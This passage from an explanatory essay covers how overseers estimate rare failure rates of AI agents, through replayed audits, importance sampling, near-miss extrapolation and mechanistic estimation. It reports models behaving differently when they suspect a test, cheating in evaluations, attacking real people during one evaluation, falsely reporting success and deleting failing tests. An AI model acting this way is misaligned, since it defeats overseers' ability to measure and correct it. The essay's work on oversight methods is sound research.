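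A more capable model might spot flaws that this judge missed. The original session also helps less as the new agent departs further from the old one's path, which is when overseers most need to know how the agent behaves rather than guess.

### New and rare kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before anyone was tracking it. In a retrospective check, the automated audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is only one success, and it involved a fairly common behaviour.

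For GPT-5.4, the researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of real conversations to detect it. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and they allowed for up to 10 new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing any of them below 5 per cent, the chance of missing each one had to be below 0.5 per cent. A kind expected to appear 20 times in the sample has about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Twenty appearances in 700,000 conversations is a rate of about 28.6 in a million.

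The audit found no new kind of failure. By the rule of three, 700,000 clean reviews would give an upper limit of about 4 in a million on the rate of a failure that reviewers recognise on sight. The threshold here is higher because a pattern that nobody has described yet is harder to notice, and it still depends on the assumption that ten examples are always enough.

Like any random sample, a replay will usually miss failures much rarer than this. It also cannot reveal a failure if its trigger isn't in any of the old prefixes.

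### When the model recognises the test

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.38 per cent of real conversations for tests. Crude cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py, often gave the tests away.

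A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or cheating, the reasoning included a remark that this was an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real use, it did so in 0.018 per cent. For replayed conversations, every measure of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use. That is a strong argument for replay, although later models may detect signs that GPT-5.2 missed, such as earlier replies in a style unlike their own.

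The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Suppose the coding agent passed all 10,000 of its overseers' tests but likewise wrote in 9,600 of them that it suspected a test. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, those 9,600 passes are no evidence of how it behaves in real work. The other 400 limit its failure rate only to 3 in 400, or 7,500 bad actions in a million, instead of the 300 in a million if all 10,000 passes counted. Even that limit holds only if the agent writes down every suspicion and the 400 cases resemble ordinary work. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

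A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would, so the effect on the estimate depends on how much suspicion changes its behaviour. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. A test that produced the 7 per cent figure would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate almost fivefold, though the work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

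Agents can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work.

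Overseers therefore cannot correct for a model's recognition of tests by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate. They would need to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which is roughly what they were trying to measure. Published figures often omit this. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

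Models also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed nothing was real. An agent that mistakes real work for a test may behave as it does in tests.

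## Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

A random sample of the coding agent's actions consists almost entirely of good ones. Overseers who have some idea where the agent goes wrong can review more actions of that kind and then correct their estimates for the oversampling. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

Let *P* be the distribution of the agent's real actions, and let *Q*, the *proposal distribution*, be the one from which the overseers choose to draw. If they draw *n* actions from *Q*, their estimate of the failure rate is

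(1/*n*) · Σ *f*(*x*) · *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the reviewed actions and *f*(*x*) is 1 if action *x* is bad and 0 if it isn't. The ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is the action's weight. If the overseers draw some kind of action ten times as often as it occurs in real work, each one counts a tenth as much, and the two effects cancel. The average of *f* · *P*/*Q* under *Q* therefore equals the average of *f* under *P*, which is the true failure rate. The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it comes out right on average.

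This holds only if *Q* gives every possible failure some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for failures that can never enter the sample.

### A worked example

The agent in the earlier example took 500 bad actions in a million, all among the 5 per cent affected by tool breakdowns, where 1 action in 100 was bad. A random sample of 10,000 actions would contain about 5 bad ones. That count typically varies by about 2 from one sample to another, so the estimated rate of bad actions would be off by about 45 per cent.

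Now the overseers spend half their reviews on actions during breakdowns and half on ordinary actions. The weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for actions during breakdowns and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for ordinary ones. In the 5,000 reviews of actions during breakdowns, the overseers find about 50 bad actions, so the estimate is 50 × 0.1/10,000, or 500 in a million. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7, so the error falls to 14 per cent. Random sampling would take 100,000 reviews to be as accurate.

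For the next version of the agent, the overseers go further and spend 99 per cent of their reviews on breakdowns, which leaves 100 for ordinary actions. The weights become 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05, and 0.95/0.01 = 95. But this version has a second fault. It falsely reports success in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary actions, which adds 950 bad actions and brings the total to 1,450. The overseers' estimate now depends on how many of the 950 happen to be among their 100 ordinary reviews:

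| False reports among the 100 reviews | How often this happens | Estimated bad actions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | about 500 |
| 1 | 9% | about 10,000 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 19,500 or more |

These estimates average 1,450, the true number, but no single sample gives an estimate close to that. Nine times in ten, the overseers find about 99 bad actions, all with the same small weight, and report 500 with a standard error of 50. This result looks more precise than the previous one but is only about a third of the true number. Statisticians call this problem *under-coverage*, which means that samples drawn from the proposal almost never include a region that contains many of the failures.

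These overseers could still protect themselves, because they know they reviewed only 100 ordinary actions. By the rule of three, 100 clean reviews are consistent with up to 28,500 bad actions among the 950,000. Overseers cannot do this calculation for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

Defensive sampling partly remedies this by drawing some of the cases from *P* itself. If a tenth of the draws come from *P*, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the number of ordinary reviews would rise from 100 to about 1,040, and the chance of missing the second fault would fall from 90 to 35 per cent.

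Importance sampling also improves on reviewing only the actions that a cheaper model rates most suspicious. The overseers could instead pick each action with a probability that is never zero and rises with its rating. They would still catch many bad actions, and they would know every weight exactly because they set the probabilities themselves.

### Learning where the failures are

The overseers in the example knew in advance that breakdowns were risky. The *cross-entropy method* is a way to learn a proposal from the failures themselves. Kim and colleagues used it to obtain the failure rates of small language models on school maths. Their problems have slots for names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each template, and *P* picks every version equally often. The method works like this:

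1. Start with a *Q* that picks every value of every slot equally often.
2. Draw a batch of problems from *Q*, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong. If there are none, draw again from the same *Q*.
3. For each slot, work out how often each value occurs among the failures, weighting each failure by *P*/*Q*. Without the weights, a value would gain ground merely because *Q* already favoured it.
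4. Move *Q* a tenth of the way towards these shares, and repeat from step 2, for ten rounds in all.
5. Mix some of *P* back in, as in defensive sampling, and use the result for importance sampling.

This saves work only if the failures cluster, and they did. On a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of them, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another template, 86 per cent of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came from a single value, which led it to convert needlessly between cups and teaspoons.

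For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For every other pairing of model and template, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of at most about 17, and in some cases not at all. The figure of 156 depends on counting a failure only when the majority of 16 answers was wrong. With 4 answers, the factor for the same model and template was 1.06. Majority voting removes chance errors and leaves those that a model makes repeatedly on the same inputs, which are the easiest to target. A coding agent usually acts once, without a majority vote, so its overseers should expect a smaller gain.

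The failure rates of 0.0254 and 0.0614 per cent given earlier came from this method. They differ by a factor of 2.4, although both models are right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues used a million draws for each estimate, which was practical because a program can check the answers to maths problems.

The method was tested on only nine templates of school maths and three small models. Most of the measured failure rates were at least one in 10,000, well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines" implies, and the researchers left out pairings of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method also has to find some failures by ordinary sampling before it can learn where others are likely. It needs the inputs described as a short list of slots, and nobody has such a description for the jobs that people give a coding agent.

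### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Subset simulation* divides the journey to a rare failure into steps that are not rare. Suppose that *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₘ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, and that *F*ₘ is the failure itself. Then

*P*(*F*ₘ) = *P*(*F*₁) × *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × *P*(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁),

where *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) is the probability of *F*₂ among cases that already satisfy *F*₁. A probability of one in a thousand becomes three probabilities of one in ten, and each of those takes only a modest sample to estimate.

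Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to language models with a system called RARETRAP. Among other things, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, answers a prompt with at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a great deal of computing. They began with 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the response still had at least 878 tokens. The changes follow a rule that preserves the relative frequencies of the remaining prompts. This produced a new set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth of the responses had at least 1,719 tokens. In the next set, the longest tenth had at least 8,118, and in the last set about a third reached 20,000. The estimate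 is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. The procedure took 3,700 evaluations, and a random sample of that size would have contained about one such response.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four other cases. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the 95 per cent interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

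The probability of 1 in 3,000 applies to RARETRAP's prompts, not to those of Claude's real users. RARETRAP generates each prompt, a string of 40 tokens, from random numbers using the token representations of a second model, the surrogate. A safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts and therefore the estimated probability. For one Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response was 55 per cent when the model was its own surrogate and 0.9 per cent when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The probabilities are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With the Qwen surrogate, the probability of a 20,000-token response ranged from 0.1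 per cent to 100 per cent across ten models.

Subset simulation also needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to the failure. Response length is such a score. If the coding agent either copies a password into a log file or doesn't, there may be no series of near misses to guide the sampling.

### Making the failure common

A model that chooses its words partly at random can respond well to a prompt thousands of times and badly once. To measure this risk, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and alter the model until the failure is common. The altered model serves as *Q* and the original as *P*. Both assign an exact probability to any text, so the weights are easy to compute. But each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become very large. If the original model assigns each of 50 tokens a probability 1.2 times as high as the altered model does, the weight of the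 whole text is about 9,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model in small steps. Each step raises a signal that tends to accompany the event, such as the probability of a particular word, and penalises large departures from the model's original choices. If the penalty is too weak, the altered model produces the event in only a few easy ways, and if it is too strong, the model hardly produces the event at all. The training program adjusts the penalty according to how much the weights vary.

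In most of their 319 test events, a particular word appears in the continuation of *Once upon a time*. They chose these events because they could independently calculate the true probabilities, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method reduced the computation needed for an estimate by a factor of more than 800 on average, including the computation used for training. On GPT-2 Small, 128 samples from the altered model were then typically enough to put 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

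The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient as random sampling, and for the most common event of this kind it was about 150 times less efficient. The altered model has to cover every order in which the words can appear, and real misbehaviour presumably takes many more forms.

Yang and colleagues also say that the weights cannot show whether the altered model has missed something. In the worked example, the 99 bad actions all had the same weight, so the weights would pass any test of stability, even though the false reports of success were absent.

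An alternative method, borrowed from physics, leaves the model unchanged. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a text at a random point, have a small story-writing model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual texts. Yang and colleagues tried this on the events they were studying, with somewhat more computing than their own method used, and it never produced an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

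Retraining a model for every event is expensive, but developers often have a suitable alteration already. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a model that its developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to make some failure rarer, and they run that change backwards. For each next token, they set

log *p*_α = log *p*_base + α · (log *p*_base − log *p*_tuned) + a constant,

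where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, at α = 0 it is the model before fine-tuning, and positive values go past that point, to models that should fail more often than either.

In their main example, a model writes a line of Python to compare two secret codes. An ordinary equality test can leak information through its running time, so the safe version always takes the same time. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failures, but 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at α = 4.5. To choose α, Reichherzer and colleagues measure how far the outputs shift from the original model's as α varies, which requires no labels. They then judge a single batch of outputs at the chosen α. From the token probabilities of the failures in that batch, they estimate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and they extrapolate linearly back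 to α = −1. As a cross-check, they apply importance sampling to the same batch.

Of the 41 straight-line estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. All this evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

The cross-check found a real case of under-coverage. On one security task, the fine-tuned model failed about 120 times in a million, but none of its faulty programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Importance sampling put the failure rate at 1.3 per cent of its true value (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 2 per cent), while the straight-line estimate was only 31 per cent too high. When the amplified model did produce nearly all the same faulty programs, importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two, and on one task the straight-line estimate was five times too high.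 An auditor cannot tell which situation applies without a large collection of real failures, but a hundredfold gap between the two estimates, as in the first case, is a good reason to distrust at least one of them.

ALE and iterative unalignment both require the model's token probabilities, and ALE requires them for two versions of the model. Developers have these for their own systems, but customers and outside auditors often don't.

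### How faithful learned proposals are

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a test for proposals of this kind. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B to generate 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, then searched the responses for simple unwanted features such as profanity, stray Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. This gave them the frequency of each feature and typical examples of it. They then made 21 tasks, in which the probability of the feature ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A good proposal should produce the feature at least a tenth of the time, in responses that the original model might plausibly have written.

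None of the methods Xun and colleagues tried both took little compute and produced responses like the real examples. Giving the model an instruction that encouraged the behaviour took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and remained unlike the real examples. Steering the model's internal activity produced strings of garbled swearing in one case. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving with more data, but it requires first finding those examples by random sampling. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly beat it. Xun and colleagues did not test ALE or iterative unalignment, and the only feedback they gave each method was whether a response had the feature, with no signal for near misses.

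They also used the proposals to estimate the probabilities, with 960 draws each. The estimates from fine-tuning with the largest budget, about four million runs, were off by a factor of about four on average. Four million random responses would contain about 40 examples of even the rarest feature, enough to estimate its probability to within 16 per cent without any proposal. The best instruction-based methods took far less computation to set up, but their estimates were off by factors of roughly 20 to 90.

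The less faithful a proposal is, the more draws it takes to give an accurate estimate. Among proposals that needed fewer than 960 draws, the median estimate was only 7 per cent below the true probability. Most of the others also gave estimates that were too low, and the error grew with the number of draws they needed. A poor proposal is therefore likely to make the agent look safer than it is.

### Red teaming

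In *red teaming*, people or AI systems try to make a model fail by any means they can find. Like importance sampling, it concentrates on inputs that are likely to cause trouble, but it does not weight the results to correct for that concentration. If a red team gets the coding agent to leak a password in 40 of 100 attempts, the developer learns that such leaks are possible and gets 40 examples to use for training. The developer still cannot tell from those attempts whether the agent will leak a password once in a thousand actions of real work or once in a billion.

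It is usually impossible to add the weights afterwards, because they require both the probability that the red team would try a given input and the probability that that input would turn up in real use. A team that keeps changing its approach in response to what worked last time rarely knows the first probability, and a prompt that took hours of trial and error to construct may have a close to zero probability of turning up in real use.

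Red teaming is the better method when an attacker will choose the inputs. If red teamers find a reliable way to extract a company's passwords from an agent, the company learns that outsiders can do it too, even if the agent would almost never leak them in ordinary work.

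## Estimating failure rates when no failure has been seen

Importance sampling and red teaming both depend on finding failures. Ten thousand clean random reviews put an upper bound of about 300 in a million on the coding agent's rate of bad actions, but its overseers cannot estimate the true rate from them. An agent that fails once in 100,000 actions would very probably pass this review, as would one that fails once in 100 billion.

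Some researchers try to tell such agents apart by measuring how close each one comes to failing and extrapolating from the closest calls. Others try to calculate the failure rate from the network's weights, without waiting for it to fail.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model can refuse a query 999 times and then give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a particular behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This measure can show that one query is riskier than another even when both received harmless replies.

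A model often has some chance of answering a harmful request that it refused when tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model trained to refuse them. When the model always picked the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When its answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

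Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, from −2.22 at *p* = 0.0001 to −1.93 at 0.001 and 0.37 at 0.5. It has no upper or lower limit, so extending a straight line can never lead to a probability above 1.

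The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. If it is the type called Gumbel, the fraction *S*(ψ) of queries that score above ψ satisfies, for high scores,

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

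The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw a test set of queries from the same distribution as the deployment, estimate each one's elicitation probability and convert it to a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for roughly one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for roughly one in 100.
3. Fit *a* and *b* to these ten points by least squares.
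4. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* = 1/*n*, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The overseers restore the project to 1,000 random points in the agent's log. At each point, they estimate the probability that the agent will delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. The fitted line passes through *p* = 0.0001 at one situation in 100 and *p* = 0.001 at one in 1,000. The score therefore rises by 0.29 whenever the number of situations grows tenfold:

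| Number of situations | Forecast of the highest score | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

If the agent had acted only once at each of the 1,000 points, the overseers would almost certainly have seen no deleted tests. They can still use the line to forecast that the agent has a 5 per cent chance of deleting the test in the worst of a million situations. They can also estimate that the agent is more likely than not to delete the test in about one situation in 100 billion.

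Small probabilities add up, so the worst situation is not the only danger. If each of a million actions has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by randomly drawing elicitation probabilities from the test set and, for the rarest queries, from the extended line.

Measuring a probability of 0.0001 by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs for each query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. This takes little compute, but it misses every other wording of the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, using importance sampling from a version of the model whose internal activity they had steered towards compliance.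 Their method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and they report that its results accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested. They also found that an innocent rewording can change a query's probability of eliciting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so overseers cannot assume that two similar-looking situations are equally safe.

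### Tests of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues' main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. The researchers used small sets of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets, then checked the forecasts against the actual values. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72 per cent were that close.

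The researchers compared the straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones. The baseline underestimated the worst query's risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight line was still imprecise, with an average error on a logarithmic scale equivalent to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor much larger than 50.

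Other tests came closer to the behaviour that overseers care about. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked whether they contained a key part of the instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller when no test query had yet made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The average errors were then 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

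None of these forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the size of the test, because the researchers needed to measure the actual result for comparison. Forecasting a million actions from 1,000 is at that limit. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

### Failures that leave no near misses

The ten highest scores are informative only if the worst failures in deployment arise in the same way as the near misses in the sample. Suppose the agent in the invented example also deletes tests whenever a file contains a certain comment, which happens in one situation in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 situations has a 1 per cent chance of including that comment. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary situations, and the overseers still forecast a 5 per cent chance of a deleted test in the worst of a million situations. But about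 ten of those million situations contain the comment, and in each of them the agent deletes a test almost every time.

Running the agent more often in each test situation would not help, since it would only measure the ordinary situations more precisely. A better curve would not help either. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

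Their experiments also show the method failing on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and scored each one by the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' headline result relies on a much longer extrapolation, to a hundred times as many prompts.

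Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. The first is chance in which queries enter the test set. With the standard way of fitting the line, this usually makes forecasts too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34 per cent were too low. The second is curvature in the scores. If they rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The third is a rare kind of input missing from the test set, which makes the forecast too low.

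Overseers could try to estimate the curvature from their data. Statisticians summarise the shape of a tail with a number, ξ, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for the exponential tails that the straight line assumes, and negative for tails with an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns against relying on such estimates for language models.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment, make a forecast from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only adjustments that lower individual risk scores, because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model must never reveal a password, this training reduced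 the squared error of the forecast on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. But the method can only address rare failures if the large training set contains the inputs that cause them. If the coding agent's trigger never appears there, the forecasts will look accurate throughout training and the hidden fault will remain.

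### Calculating from the model's structure

A network's response to a trigger must be encoded somewhere in its weights, even if no test ever includes the trigger. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate failure rates from the weights. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a "catastrophe detector", a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Such a detector can make mistakes, but even with a perfect one, researchers would still have to find out how often it would label an output catastrophic.

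Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. For the coding agent, the conditions might be that it has an administrator's password, that the backups have failed and that it mistakes the live database for a test copy. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Overseers would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see this happen once. If they know how the alarm depends on the three conditions, they can measure the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, which the Center estimates would take roughly three million runs. Measuring each probability to within 10 per cent would take about a hundred times as many, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

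The multiplication goes badly wrong if the conditions share a cause. Suppose all three arise only during maintenance, which accounts for one action in 1,000, and that during maintenance each holds independently with a probability of one in 1,000. Each condition still has an overall probability of one in a million. But the probability of all three is now

10⁻³ × (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 10⁻¹²,

a million times the earlier estimate. If the three conditions always occurred together, it would be 10⁻⁶, a million million times the estimate. Three million random runs would probably not expose the maintenance problem, because even two of the conditions would coincide only once in a billion runs. Overseers who knew about maintenance could multiply the probabilities within it and get the right answer.

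The same error can occur in a circuit with three inputs. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be independent coin flips, and let the circuit output 1 if both (*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃) are true. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because both brackets contain *x*₂. An explanation of the circuit has to include this shared input.

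The Center calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows by deduction from the structure of the network. It has no formal definition of the term, but gives an example of how such an estimate differs from sampling. Suppose the only available explanation of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried, out of 2^*n* possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic method would give 100/2^*n*, because it has no structural reason to assume that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, the Center believes that a short explanation of this exists, but a mechanistic method needs that explanation to estimate the average correctly.

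These explanations are meant for an algorithm, which would take one as input and calculate the failure rate. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks instead aims for partial explanations that humans can understand.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center's main conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a mechanistic algorithm with the right explanation can estimate anything about a network that random sampling can, at least as accurately and in about the same time.

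To state it in symbols, let *M* be a type of network and θ the parameters of a particular one. The network receives a random input *x* and a random context *c*, which in effect picks the question to answer about it. For each *c*, let μ(*c*) be the network's average output over *x*, and σ²(*c*) the variance of that output. The conjecture is that every type of network *M* has a mechanistic estimator *G*, and every θ has an explanation π of at most about the same size as θ, such that for every error tolerance ε,

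average over *c* of (*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*))² ≤ ε² · average over *c* of σ²(*c*),

and *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network. At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs, and the right-hand side is the average squared error from taking 10,000 random samples. The context is there to prevent a trick. Without it, there would be only one number to estimate, and the explanation could simply state it.

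The argument for the conjecture is that a difference large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have an average output of 0.49 where simple reasoning predicts 0.5, a difference that about 10,000 random samples would reveal. Parts of the circuit may share inputs, which can be included in the explanation. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that, but an algorithm given the positions of those ten bits can try every combination.

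When failures are rare, matching the squared error of sampling is a weak standard. If the failure rate is one in a million, an estimate from 10,000 random runs has an average squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate of zero, which requires no work, has a squared error of 10⁻¹². *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that almost never opens. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some networks contain randomness that no explanation could describe more briefly. It expects a mechanistic method that always matches sampling to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depended on such structure.

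### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared an early form of this approach with importance sampling. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of text, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

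The two importance sampling methods find inputs that produce the target token by using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the output. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, without searching for inputs that do.

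The better of two versions records, for each random input, the vector of numbers from which the model computes its final token scores. It splits every vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs give more than four billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would make the target token the top choice.

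By this measure, both importance sampling methods, which look for failures, beat the method above, which relies on reasoning about them. A simpler version of that method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, did worse still, barely beating the best constant guess.

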